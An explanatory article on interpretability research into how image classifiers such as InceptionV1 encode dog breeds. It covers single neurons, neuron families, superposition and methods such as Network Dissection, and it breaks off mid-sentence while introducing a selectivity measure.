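# How image classifiers encode dog breeds: single neurons, families of neurons and distributed patterns

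## What would it mean for "dog" to be carried by one neuron, by a family of neurons or by a pattern?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. Most modern classifiers are artificial neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants are set by training on labelled photographs. Many of the best-studied ones were trained on ImageNet, a collection whose contest used a thousand categories, more than a hundred of them dog breeds. A classifier that does well on these categories can tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, so some of its arithmetic must give different results for the two breeds.

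Interpretability is the study of how trained networks work inside, including how they represent a concept such as "dog". A single neuron, which is one unit of the network, might stand for "dog". A group of neurons might do so together, each tuned to a breed or a kind of dog. Or no single neuron might stand for "dog" or a breed, and both might exist only as patterns over many neurons. Neuroscientists debated the same possibilities in the brain long before ImageNet existed, and nicknamed a neuron devoted to one familiar person a "grandmother cell".

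### Neurons, layers and directions

A network of this kind works in layers. The first layer takes in the pixel values, later layers take in what earlier ones put out, and the last layer gives one score per category. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and in a very common design replaces a negative result with zero:

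activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs. Training changes the weights and constants in small steps so that the final scores fit the labels better, and nobody chooses what any neuron inside the network responds to.

Most neuron-level work on dogs uses convolutional networks, in which a neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image. Each neuron therefore produces a map of activations (also called a channel) for each photograph, and researchers usually reduce the map to its maximum or its mean. The maximum shows whether a pattern occurs anywhere in the picture, while the mean also depends on how much of the picture the pattern fills.

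For one photograph, the activations of all the neurons in a layer form a list of numbers, a₁ to aₙ. A direction is a weighted combination of these numbers, v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with a weight of one on itself and zero on every other neuron. Directions matter because every neuron in the next layer first computes a weighted sum of this kind. So a later neuron can use "dog" just as easily when a combination of forty neurons encodes it as when a single neuron does.

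### ImageNet's dogs

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English concepts in a tree. The contest that made ImageNet famous used 1000 of those categories. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of them with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

A classifier with the standard 1000 outputs has 118 for domestic dog breeds, according to the full list of categories in the appendix of the paper by Russakovsky and colleagues. This counts the three sizes of poodle and the three of schnauzer separately. The list also contains three wild dogs (the dingo, the dhole and the African hunting dog), which would bring the total to 121. A figure caption in the same paper gives 120 breeds, and ImageNet (2012) advertised a side contest that year on "120 dog sub-classes".

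More important than the count is a rule the organisers followed in choosing categories: no category may be an ancestor of another in the tree. Since "beagle" and "pug" are on the list, "dog" cannot be. A photograph of a beagle carries the label "beagle" and no other, so training never directly rewards a network for recognising dogs as such. A neuron for dogs in general, if one exists, arises because it helps with the breeds or with telling them from everything else. (A separate contest on locating objects did have a "dog" category, among only 200.)

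Dogs within a breed also vary in appearance. Russakovsky and colleagues note that a person who has seen thirteen kelpies, all with black coats, may wrongly conclude that a brown one isn't a kelpie. A neuron for kelpies would have to respond across coat colours, ages and poses.

### Local and distributed codes

The standard definitions come from psychology. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a representation local when it uses "one computing element for each entity". In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps to represent many entities. A hundred identical copies of a beagle neuron would therefore not be a distributed code, because none of them would help to represent anything else.

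They argued for distributed codes partly because such codes are efficient. If a neuron is either on or off, and is on for a fraction p of the inputs, it conveys −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits on average. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs for each category, so a perfect beagle neuron would be on for one photograph in a thousand and convey about 0.011 bits. A perfect neuron for the 118 breeds together would be on for 11.8% of the photographs and convey about 0.52 bits. A neuron conveys at most one bit, when it is on half the time, so a layer full of single-breed neurons would leave most of its capacity unused.

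Hinton and colleagues also described how one code could represent both a general kind and its members, using apes as an example. One group of units has the same pattern for every ape, and a second group has a different pattern for each species. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes connections from both groups, so the new fact carries over in part to gorillas. If it then learns that other apes dislike onions, further changes weaken the link from the shared pattern and leave the fact attached to chimpanzees. A breed classifier could use the same scheme, with "dog" in place of ape and "beagle" in place of chimpanzee. The more general the kind, the fewer units encode it, because the pattern for a beagle contains the pattern for a dog and adds to it.

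Some codes fall between these two extremes. Thorpe (1989) described four example codes for coloured shapes, ranging from local through semi-local and semi-distributed to highly distributed, and Olah (2023) reviews them in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*. With four colours and four shapes, the local code uses one neuron for each of the sixteen pairs. The semi-local code uses one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all, so a green square activates two of them. The semi-distributed code also represents colours and shapes separately, but each colour or shape is represented by a combination of neurons. For example, two neurons together mean "green" and another two mean "square". The highly distributed code needs only four neurons, just as four binary digits can represent sixteen numbers, but no neuron means anything on its own.

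Olah argues that the series mixes two different strategies, so it isn't a single scale. Both involve features, which are properties of the input, such as green. In composition, a network represents a thing by combining features that are meaningful separately. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, along directions that overlap.

There is a trade-off between the two strategies because both use the same limited set of patterns. With m on-off neurons there are 2ᵐ possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n cannot exceed m. If only one feature ever occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent up to 2ᵐ features. Seven on-off neurons could therefore give each of 118 dog breeds its own pattern, since 2⁷ is 128, provided that no picture contained two breeds. Representing every possible mixture of breeds would take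 118 neurons. Real features fall between these two cases because most are absent from most pictures. This sparseness lets a network combine a few features at a time while still storing more features than it has neurons.

### Five codes for dogs

The tables below apply these ideas to four dog breeds and a cat, using invented numbers from 0 to 1. Each row shows one neuron's tuning curve, which is its average activation for each kind of animal pictured.

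**One generic dog neuron.**

| Neuron | Beagle | Golden retriever | Siberian husky | Pug | Tabby cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

This neuron would respond about equally to every breed and less to the cat. It can't distinguish one breed from another, so the network would need other neurons to name the breed. The row is also weaker evidence of a dog neuron than it looks, because a neuron that responded to collars and leads, or to large wet noses, could produce similar numbers.

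**A breed family with one neuron per breed.**

| Neuron | Beagle | Golden retriever | Siberian husky | Pug | Tabby cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Here a recording shows a single sharp peak. No neuron stands for "dog", yet the sum of the four activations is 1 for every dog and 0 for the cat. This can mislead researchers who use linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained to read out a label from a layer's activations. A probe for "dog" would succeed perfectly on this layer, but it may only be adding up the breeds. Olah gives the similar example of a code with one neuron per coloured shape, where a probe can find "red" though it seems wrong to say that the code has a feature for red.

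**A broadly tuned family.**

| Neuron | Beagle | Golden retriever | Siberian husky | Pug | Tabby cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

In a family, each neuron still responds most strongly to one breed, but it also responds to other dogs, more strongly the more they resemble that breed. Plotting its activation across breeds, ordered by resemblance, would show a hill instead of a spike. A neuron that responds most to beagles might activate moderately for a pug or for a beagle half hidden behind a sofa, so only a comparison across the family can identify the breed. Neurons tuned to curves at different angles are the textbook example of such a family. Whether one of these families amounts to a single feature with several dimensions is a further question.

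Broad tuning looks sloppy, and Hinton and colleagues showed why it need not be. They called it coarse coding. Picture the things to be encoded as points in a space of k dimensions, and let each neuron respond to every point within a radius r of its centre. As a point moves through the space, the set of active neurons changes each time the point crosses the edge of some neuron's zone. More crossings mean finer discrimination. The number of crossings along a line grows with the number of zones whose centres lie within r of the line, so for n neurons

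accuracy ∝ n · rᵏ⁻¹

When each neuron covers its own small zone and the zones do not overlap, accuracy grows only as the k-th root of n, where n is the number of neurons and k is the number of dimensions. With overlapping zones in six dimensions, doubling the radius of the zones multiplies accuracy by 32.

Coarse coding fails when many things must be represented in the same space at once, as they might be for a photograph of a dog show. It also works well only when neighbouring points should have similar effects on the next layer, and a breed classifier often needs them to have different effects. Norfolk and Norwich terriers, for example, are close neighbours in any space of dog appearance but have different labels. Coarse coding should therefore suit the middle of a network better than its end.

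**A composition of attributes.**

| Neuron | Beagle | Golden retriever | Siberian husky | Pug | Tabby cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long snout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pointed ears | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Drooping ears | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Long coat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No two columns are alike, so the four neurons together identify all five animals, although none of them represents a particular breed or dogs in general. The pointed-ears neuron responds to the husky and the cat but not to the other dogs, so anyone who hadn't thought of ears would see it as an unreliable dog neuron. An advantage of this code is that a breed that never appeared in training still gets a sensible pattern, made up of familiar features.

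Its weakness is the binding problem, which Hinton and colleagues discuss. If a husky and a beagle share a picture, all four neurons are on, and nothing in the pattern shows which ears go with which coat. (A convolutional network partly avoids this as long as it keeps activations separate by position.) The same difficulty affects a single dog. Suppose a category included dogs with pointed ears and long coats, and dogs with drooping ears and short coats, but not dogs with the other two combinations. No weighted sum of separate ear and coat neurons could pick it out. The totals for the two types that belong add up to the sum of the weights on pointed ears, drooping ears and long coat (a short coat adds nothing), and so do the totals for the two types that don't. The types that belong therefore cannot both lie above a threshold while the others both lie below it. The network would need an extra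 layer, with neurons for particular combinations of ears and coat.

**Superposition with unrelated things.** This table needs a sixth column.

| Neuron | Beagle | Golden retriever | Siberian husky | Pug | Tabby cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Six things share four neurons, and each thing activates a different pair. To detect a beagle, a later neuron adds the activations of neurons 1 and 2. The total is 2 for a beagle and at most 1 for anything else, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them. This code becomes ambiguous when things occur together. A beagle beside a golden retriever turns on all four neurons, and so does a husky beside a pug, so the activations can't distinguish the two scenes.

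A layer can represent every breed and still have no direction for "dog". In this example, the beagle and the golden retriever together use each neuron once, as do the husky and the pug, and the cat and the car. By the same arithmetic as before, no weighted sum can put all four dogs above a threshold and leave both the cat and the car below it. A real network can avoid this, because hundreds of neurons leave room for directions that barely overlap, and training may give all the breeds something in common.

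Neuron 2 responds to beagles, pugs and cars. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated things like these polysemantic. Anyone who tested neuron 2 only on animals would see it respond just to beagles and pugs, and would wrongly label it a detector for smooth-coated dogs.

### "Local" relative to what?

That last mistake is close to the centre of a dispute about the brain. In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that neurons with very selective responses, such as to one face, favour theories with dedicated units over theories with distributed patterns. In 2010 Plaut and McClelland replied, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, that such recordings cannot support this conclusion. In one of the studies at issue, which covered 850 neurons, one neuron responded strongly to a single face out of 27 and weakly to another. It might have been responding to some part of that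 face that the other 26 lacked. Showing that a neuron responds to only one thing would require testing it on every possible thing.

Bowers's defence, as Plaut and McClelland quote him, was that what matters is whether a neuron "codes for" more than one thing, not whether it responds to more than one. The distinction is fair. In a well-known model of reading with one unit per word, the letters of "blur" also partly activate the unit for "blue", but nobody concludes that the unit codes for both words. By this standard, a neuron that responds weakly to a basset can still code only for beagles. But the distinction makes the dispute hard to settle by recording alone, since a broadly tuned family of neurons would also respond mildly to similar things.

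Plaut and McClelland suggest that Bowers's claim is about knowledge, which sits in the connections, rather than activity. If you remove the unit for "time" from the reading model, the model no longer treats "time" as a word. On this interpretation, the way to test a beagle neuron is to remove it and see what the classifier loses.

Their deeper objection is that a code is local or distributed only relative to a chosen set of entities. The reading model has a layer of letter units beneath its word units. That layer is local for letters and distributed for words, because each word activates several letter units and each letter occurs in many words. Course slides from the University of Toronto compare "distributed" to "moving", which means little unless you say relative to what.

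The tables show this. The attribute code is local for ears and coats and distributed for breeds. The breed family is local for breeds, but it fits neither definition well for "dog or cat?" because many neurons together represent "dog" and none of them helps represent cats. We therefore can't say whether a network has a dog neuron until we specify the list of things to compare the neuron on.

Plaut and McClelland doubt that the list of things with dedicated units could be fixed once and for all. People see most individual tulips, slices of toast and dogs in the park only once, so dedicated units would have to stand for classes rather than individuals. But any class can be divided further. A unit for "dog" doesn't distinguish breeds, a unit for "beagle" doesn't distinguish a puppy from an old dog, and wherever the dedicated units stop, some further distinction will matter to somebody. Distributed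 patterns handle this better because they can overlap as much as the things they represent resemble each other. This is a strong argument against a visual system made up entirely of dedicated units, but it has less force against a classifier with 1000 fixed labels, whose designers have already decided which distinctions count.

Plaut and McClelland also distinguish two properties that people often conflate when they call a code "distributed". Sparsity is the fraction of neurons that a given thing activates. Perplexity, in their sense, is the degree to which a given neuron responds to unrelated things. The broadly tuned family has low perplexity even though many of its neurons are active at once, whereas the superposed code has high perplexity.

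### Several codes in one network

A network can use more than one of these codes. A layer with several hundred neurons has room for a generic dog neuron, a few breed-specific neurons, some detectors for ears and snouts, and many other neurons that make no sense individually. The ape scheme combines a shared part with a distinguishing part, and either part could be a single neuron or a pattern.

The answer may also change with depth. It is already known for the last layer, which has one output per category and is therefore local for breeds by construction, with 118 outputs for dogs and none for "dog". It is also known for the input, where a single pixel is part of every picture and reveals almost nothing about what the picture shows. The dispute is about the layers in between. Plaut and McClelland argue that trained networks tend to develop dense activity when similar inputs need similar outputs,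 because overlap helps generalisation. When similar inputs need different outputs, as in face recognition, activity tends to be sparser, which avoids interference. Breed naming resembles face recognition in this respect, so if they are right, activity should become sparser, and individual neurons perhaps more specific to breeds, as the layers approach the labels.

*A null model for cortical representations with grandmothers galore* (Kreiman, 2016) also starts from the coexistence of local and distributed representations. It proposes a family of simple layered models of object recognition as a first approximation to the visual cortex. These models contain both kinds of representation at every stage, and their individual units are interpretable as long as each stage has its own definition of what is being encoded. For example, a unit in an early layer may be a good local code for an edge at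 one angle but a negligible part of the code for a beagle.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested how whole patterns combine in a vision transformer, a newer type of network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. They photographed a dog, a cat, and the two together, and found that the network's activations for the joint picture were close to the sum of those for the separate pictures. Ten further examples gave the same result beyond what chance would explain, whereas adding the pixels of the separate pictures did not give a significant match to the joint one. This supports the view that such networks combine things by adding directions, but it does not decide among the five codes. A layer with one dog neuron and one cat neuron would pass the same test, and so would the superposed code, in which sums are exact but still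 ambiguous.

Kreiman (2019) proposes that the layered models should be the null hypothesis for any claim that a neuron's response carries semantic meaning. Kreiman proposed this rule for brains, but it also suits classifiers. A neuron that responds to all four breeds and not to the cat may be responding only to snout shape and fur texture, so a fox, a wolf or a toy dog would be a better test than a fifth breed.

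## What do the dog neurons of a well-studied classifier respond to?

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a convolutional network from 2014 trained on ImageNet. Current vision models are far more accurate, but researchers have studied the individual neurons of few classifiers as closely. Much of this work came from the Circuits project, a series of articles that Chris Olah and others at OpenAI published in the online journal Distill starting in 2020.

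Researchers found many neurons in this classifier that respond to dogs. The ones they describe in detail respond to parts of a dog, such as the eyes or snout, or to a head facing a particular way. They did not publish measurements comparing these neurons' responses to different breeds.

A name such as 4b:409 means neuron 409 in layer mixed4b. The relevant layers run from mixed3a, fairly close to the pixels, to mixed5b, just before the output.

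### Curve detectors

The best-documented family of neurons in this network responds to curves, not dogs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in mixed3b that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one angle, and less as the curve turns away from it. The ten neurons' response ranges overlap and together cover the full 360 degrees, apart from a few gaps that other neurons help to fill.

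Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. The first uses feature visualization, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image to maximize one neuron's activation. For these neurons, it reliably produces a curve. Since the program adds only what raises the activation, this shows that curves cause the response. The ImageNet photographs that activate the neurons most also contain curves at the expected angle, and those that activate them moderately tend to contain flatter or slightly tilted curves. In artificial drawings, the neurons respond to curves near their preferred angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.

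When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron's activation faded and the neuron for the neighbouring angle became active. This is the main reason to call the ten curve neurons a family, because it shows that they detect rotated versions of the same thing.

The other three arguments come from the weights. A curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, arranged along the path of the curve, and negative weights from detectors for the opposite orientation. In the next layer, neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes use its output as one would expect. Finally, the researchers set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand to match this description, and these detectors behaved much like the originals.

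Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some rare stimulus other than a curve might also activate these neurons, but few claims about what a neuron detects have this much support. They also found curve detectors in three other well-known image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, though they call their evidence for such similarities between networks anecdotal.

Curves are unusually easy to study because their angle is a single number that researchers can vary. Researchers have no comparable way to turn a photograph of a beagle gradually into one of a pug while keeping everything else the same.

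### Dog heads that face left and right

Several of the same arguments apply to a group of dog neurons higher up in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues describe a circuit (a set of neurons and the weights connecting them) that spans four layers and detects dog heads.

Two parallel sets of neurons span three of these layers. One responds to heads facing left and the other to heads facing right, and each neuron has a mirror-image counterpart in the other set. The weights between the sets are often negative, so evidence for a head facing one way lowers the activation of the neurons for the other way. The circuit ends in neurons with positive weights from both sets, which respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

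A toy version shows why the negative weights matter. Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head and r the evidence for a right-facing one:

left = max(0, l − r)

right = max(0, r − l)

head = left + right

For a clear left-facing head, with l = 1 and r = 0.2, the last neuron's activation is 0.8, and it is the same for the mirror image. For a jumble of eyes, snouts and fur that supports both directions equally, l and r are both 1 and the activation is 0. If the last neuron simply added l and r, its activation would be 2 for the jumble, higher than for any real head. The weights in InceptionV1 don't cancel this neatly, but Olah and colleagues note that the circuit behaves somewhat like an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

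The positions of the weights also fit this account. Some neurons respond to a head together with a neck, and a head excites them only on the correct side of the neck. In the final step, the regions that excite the combined neuron extend in different directions for the two orientations, so that the snouts meet at the same point. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced anything this elaborate, since a neuron that ignored the arrangement of the parts would have been easier to build. The part detectors also connect more directly to the later head neurons, so the two pathways aren't the whole mechanism.

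Olah's slide talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* reports that removing the neuron for a right-facing head and neck made the network misclassify animals that faced right, which suggests that the network uses the neuron. However, Olah refers to animals, not only dogs, so the neuron may be less specific to dogs than its name implies.

The left-facing and right-facing neurons form a small family that varies by pose, and the neurons at the end of the circuit come close to a single detector for dog heads. One network can therefore contain both codes described earlier, a layer or two apart. The same mechanism could combine neurons for individual breeds, such as beagles and pugs, into a neuron for dogs in general, but the published circuit only combines directions. A neuron that responds to dog heads from every angle might still not respond to some breeds, such as poodles.

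### Eyes, snouts and whole heads

Other dog neurons appear at several depths. The appendix to *Feature Visualization*, a Distill article with pictures of the neurons in each layer, points out dog eyes in mixed4a, dogs on leashes in mixed4c and dog snouts in mixed4d. It also says that many neurons in mixed4e either distinguish between animal species or respond to several things at once. By mixed5b the pictures are mostly nonsensical collages. If neurons become more specific to breeds near the labels, as Plaut and McClelland's argument suggests, they may do so in the layers where these pictures are hardest to interpret.

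It can be hard to tell what even a single dog neuron detects. The photographs that activate neuron 4b:409 most contain dog heads, but as Olah points out in the talk, a neuron that detected snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads, might respond most to the same photographs. The image produced by feature visualization has a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as in a head, which favours the idea that the neuron detects heads. It doesn't show whether 4b:409 responds equally to a bulldog and a greyhound.

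Many neurons in the later layers have had much less attention. According to Olah's slides, the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in "early vision". If that term covers the first five layers, which have 1,056 neurons, only about a quarter of the later neurons, which include most of the dog neurons, were well understood.

### Cars stored in dog neurons

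Some of InceptionV1's dog neurons also carry information about cars. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. Olah and colleagues found that the weights to the next layer spread this car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to do something else, many of them dog detectors, rather than using it to form a better car neuron.

This is superposition in a real classifier. Olah and colleagues suggest that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as dogs and cars seldom appear together. The example is persuasive because the network already had a neuron for cars alone and then mixed its signal with others, so the overlap can't be explained by a failure to separate cars from dogs.

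Neurons that respond to a mixture of unrelated things make dog neurons harder to count. If a neuron responds strongly to dogs and weakly to cars, the photographs that activate it most may all show dogs, and an observer would call it a dog neuron without noticing its response to cars. Other mixtures are easier to see. Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle property shared by cats and cars.

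Olah and colleagues distinguish polysemantic neurons from neurons in the head circuit that respond to dog heads facing either way. Such a neuron also responds to two different cases, but both are dog heads. By the same reasoning, a neuron that responded to beagles and pugs would not be polysemantic in the way that a neuron for beagles and cars is.

### The missing breed measurements

Olah and colleagues find it unsurprising that training gives the network many neurons for dog-related features, because the network must distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish which of the codes described earlier the dog neurons use.

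Tuning curves across breeds would help distinguish those codes. The researchers thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell in their acknowledgements for pressing them in 2019 about not using tuning curves and about the importance of families of neurons. They later published tuning curves for angles, but not for breeds.

Researchers don't yet know whether the later layers contain families of neurons that vary by concept instead of geometry. Such a family might contain one neuron each for hounds, terriers and spaniels, with similar weights arranged around different features. The neurons for left-facing and right-facing heads don't form such a family, because reflection is a geometric change.

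The closest published work on breeds is *Linking in Style* (2024), which studied a ResNet-50 classifier. For each of the 2,048 units in its hidden layer, the researchers changed the unit's activation, generated an image from the changed activations, and ran the classifier on that image. They called a unit relevant to a class if this changed the class's probability by more than 0.15 on average. Several units were relevant to one class and a few to more than one. Across all units, the changes in the classifier's predictions were similar for some classes, including Chihuahua, Weimaraner and pug. Some units also corresponded to visible attributes such as long legs, larger eyes or longer ears.

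These results suggest a mixture of breed-specific and shared units, but they don't establish a breed family. They show how changing a unit affects the classifier's answer, not how the unit's response varies across breeds, as a tuning curve would. For example, a unit for long ears might affect only one breed's score because the other classes in the test had short ears. The results also depend on how faithfully the image generator reproduces the change.

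### What the strongest responses hide

Feature visualizations and top photographs show only what activates a neuron most. Breed tuning also depends on the neuron's weaker responses, so the published pictures alone are not enough to identify the breed neurons.

For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of InceptionV1's curve detectors are of clocks, so someone who saw only those might call it a clock detector. Researchers could tell that it was responding to curves by also looking at weaker activations and at which parts of the images caused them. They sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, and estimated that clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation. Some of the rest seems to have come from curves so faint that the person sorting the images missed them.

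The distortion can be large for breeds. Suppose a neuron responds to every breed, and its activations for each breed follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 2 for beagles and 0 for the other 117 breeds (on a scale where negative values are allowed). With 1,200 photographs per breed, about eight photographs would produce activations above 4.5, and seven or eight of them would be beagles. An observer looking at those photographs would naturally call this a beagle neuron, even though beagles would make up only about 4% of the roughly 23,000 photographs with activations above 1.

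The top photographs can also understate a neuron's preference. If the activations fall off exponentially instead, with the same spread and the same difference in averages, beagles make up only about 6% of the photographs at every high level of activation. The top eight would then most likely contain no beagles, even though the neuron's average response to beagles is well above its average for any other breed. Which breeds appear in the top photographs therefore depends as much on the shape of the distribution as on the breed the neuron prefers.

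Larger samples of top photographs have the same weakness. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) judged each neuron by the labels of the 100 images that activated it most, and found class-selective neurons mainly in the deeper layers. The bell-curve neuron above would look highly selective, because about 73 of its top 100 dogs would be beagles. Better measures of selectivity use all of a neuron's responses, which matters most when comparing single neurons with combinations of neurons.

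Feature visualization is also limited because it usually produces a single image, which can be more extreme than any photograph. The image for the pose-invariant dog head, for instance, has an impossible geometry. If a neuron responds almost equally to spaniels and setters, the program might produce a spaniel, a setter or a blend of the two, and none of these would show how close the two responses were. Researchers can generate a varied set of images instead, which helps to expose neurons that respond to several unrelated things. But those images are still chosen to produce strong responses, so they can't replace the neuron's average response to each breed.

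### Counting neurons labelled "dog"

An automatic method can count dog neurons in many networks. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared neurons' responses with the labels in Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked the pixels that belong to objects, parts, materials and so on. Broden has 1,197 labels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

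For each neuron, the method finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions. It then marks the regions above that level and compares them with the regions people marked for each label:

IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in either region)

IoU (intersection over union) is 1 if the regions match perfectly and 0 if they don't overlap. Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector for a label if the IoU exceeds 0.04, and if several labels qualify, they keep only the one with the highest IoU. The threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when only about 8% of each overlaps the other.

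Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, applied the method to the last convolutional layer of two networks trained on ImageNet. They found 49 object detectors for 21 different objects in AlexNet, and 858 for 75 objects in a ResNet. "Dog" was the most common object label in both networks. The averages per object are 2.3 and 11.4, so at least 3 neurons in AlexNet and 12 in the ResNet must have that label. The ResNet's actual number is probably much higher, because the axis on its chart runs to 150.

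When the same designs were trained on photographs of places, the most common object label was "water" in AlexNet and "airplane" in the ResNet. This fits Olah and colleagues' explanation that the breed categories produce the many dog neurons. Another possible explanation is that networks trained on ImageNet are trained on many photographs of dogs, since nearly 12% of its categories are dogs. An experiment that kept the photographs but merged all the breed labels into one would help distinguish the two explanations.

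Dog neurons can appear in networks trained without breed labels. On the project's web page, Bau and colleagues show two dog neurons from each of three networks trained to recognise places, not objects or breeds. The best dog neuron in each network has an IoU well above the threshold: 0.216 in a ResNet, 0.203 in GoogLeNet and 0.205 in VGG.

Dog neurons can change what they respond to when a network is retrained. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on places. Of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept their labels. Two dog neurons became a horse neuron and a cow neuron, which makes sense for a network that must recognise pastures. A neuron for white dogs became a waterfall neuron after passing through the labels "white" and "crystalline". When they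 instead took a network trained on places and continued training it on ImageNet, several of its neurons became dog detectors.

The white-dog neuron is a warning against relying on top photographs alone. Its later history suggests that whiteness was an important part of what it responded to from the start, but those photographs could have made it seem tuned to a few pale breeds such as the Samoyed. Zhou and colleagues found that many of the neurons whose labels changed kept a preference for similar shapes, textures or colours.

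The method was not designed to find breed families. Broden has a label for dogs but none for beagles or pugs, so a perfect beagle neuron could at best be labelled "dog". Its labels also omit words such as "left", so InceptionV1's left-facing and right-facing head neurons could get the same label despite their different roles. The IoU is also of little use for measuring how many kinds of dog a neuron responds to. If dogs fill 2% of the image area, a neuron whose strongest 0.5% of responses all fall on dogs scores 0.5/2 = 0.25, whether those dogs belong to every breed or only to short-haired ones.

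Even a plain "dog" label needs checking. In the last layer of an AlexNet trained on places, human judges accepted 71% of the automatic labels for neurons that people could interpret, compared with 91% of labels written by people. Labels in earlier layers are especially doubtful. A published list headed *110/384 units covering 40 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* labels a neuron in an AlexNet's third convolutional layer "dog", but that layer may be too early for a detector of whole dogs. In InceptionV1's mixed3b layer, a neuron whose best match was "cat" actually responded to whiskers pointing left. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) also found that neurons automatically labelled as object detectors missed many examples of their objects or responded to many other things.

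### Labels made of several concepts

Giving each neuron only one label severely limits how well we can describe it. For example, Bau and colleagues mention a neuron in a GoogLeNet trained on places, 4e:225, that responds to both horses and dogs, so labeling it just "dog" or "horse" would leave out half of what it does.

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas replaced single labels with logical formulas. A neuron might be labeled "dog OR horse" or "dog AND NOT grass" (invented examples). The method, as described in *CoSy* (2024), starts from single concepts and joins them with AND, OR and NOT. At each step it keeps the few formulas with the highest IoU and extends them, up to a preset length. Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to predict which image patches, pasted into a photograph, would change the network's answer, so the formulas contain some information about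 how the network behaves.

A neuron can respond reliably to dogs without being specialised for them. A formula such as "dog OR horse" can make this visible, but it doesn't by itself show whether the neuron responds to something the two animals share, such as a long furry face, or to two unrelated things.

Later work addresses two other weaknesses of the original method. Its search discards most candidate formulas, so it can miss the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) uses a search that is certain to find it. The original method also uses only a neuron's highest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide the activations into several ranges and find a formula for each. For a broadly tuned dog neuron, this could give "beagle" for the highest activations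 and "hound" or "dog" for lower ones, if the image collection had those labels.

Breed labels are now easier to obtain. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model instead of people to mark the concepts in each image, and lets users add their own concepts. Its method can also compare concepts at several levels of detail to find the level that fits each neuron best. With "dog" and the names of breeds among the concepts, it could show which InceptionV1 neurons match a breed better than they match dogs in general. If a neuron in a family responds to twenty breeds in varying degrees, a formula would still be a crude summary of it. A formula limited to three concepts, for example, would have to either name three of the breeds or use "dog".

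## How much does one neuron tell about a breed, compared with a combination of neurons?

A label or formula gives the concept that fits a neuron best, but it doesn't show how reliably the neuron's activation identifies that concept or how much better several neurons would do together. Researchers have measured both, but mostly for dogs in general or for other ImageNet categories, so conclusions about breeds must often be inferred from those results.

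### Ways to measure selectivity

Suppose we want to know how far a neuron singles out pugs. The simplest approach is to compare averages. Class-conditional mean selectivity, which Morcos and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the neuron's average activation for pugs, μ(pug), and its average for all other photographs, μ(rest):

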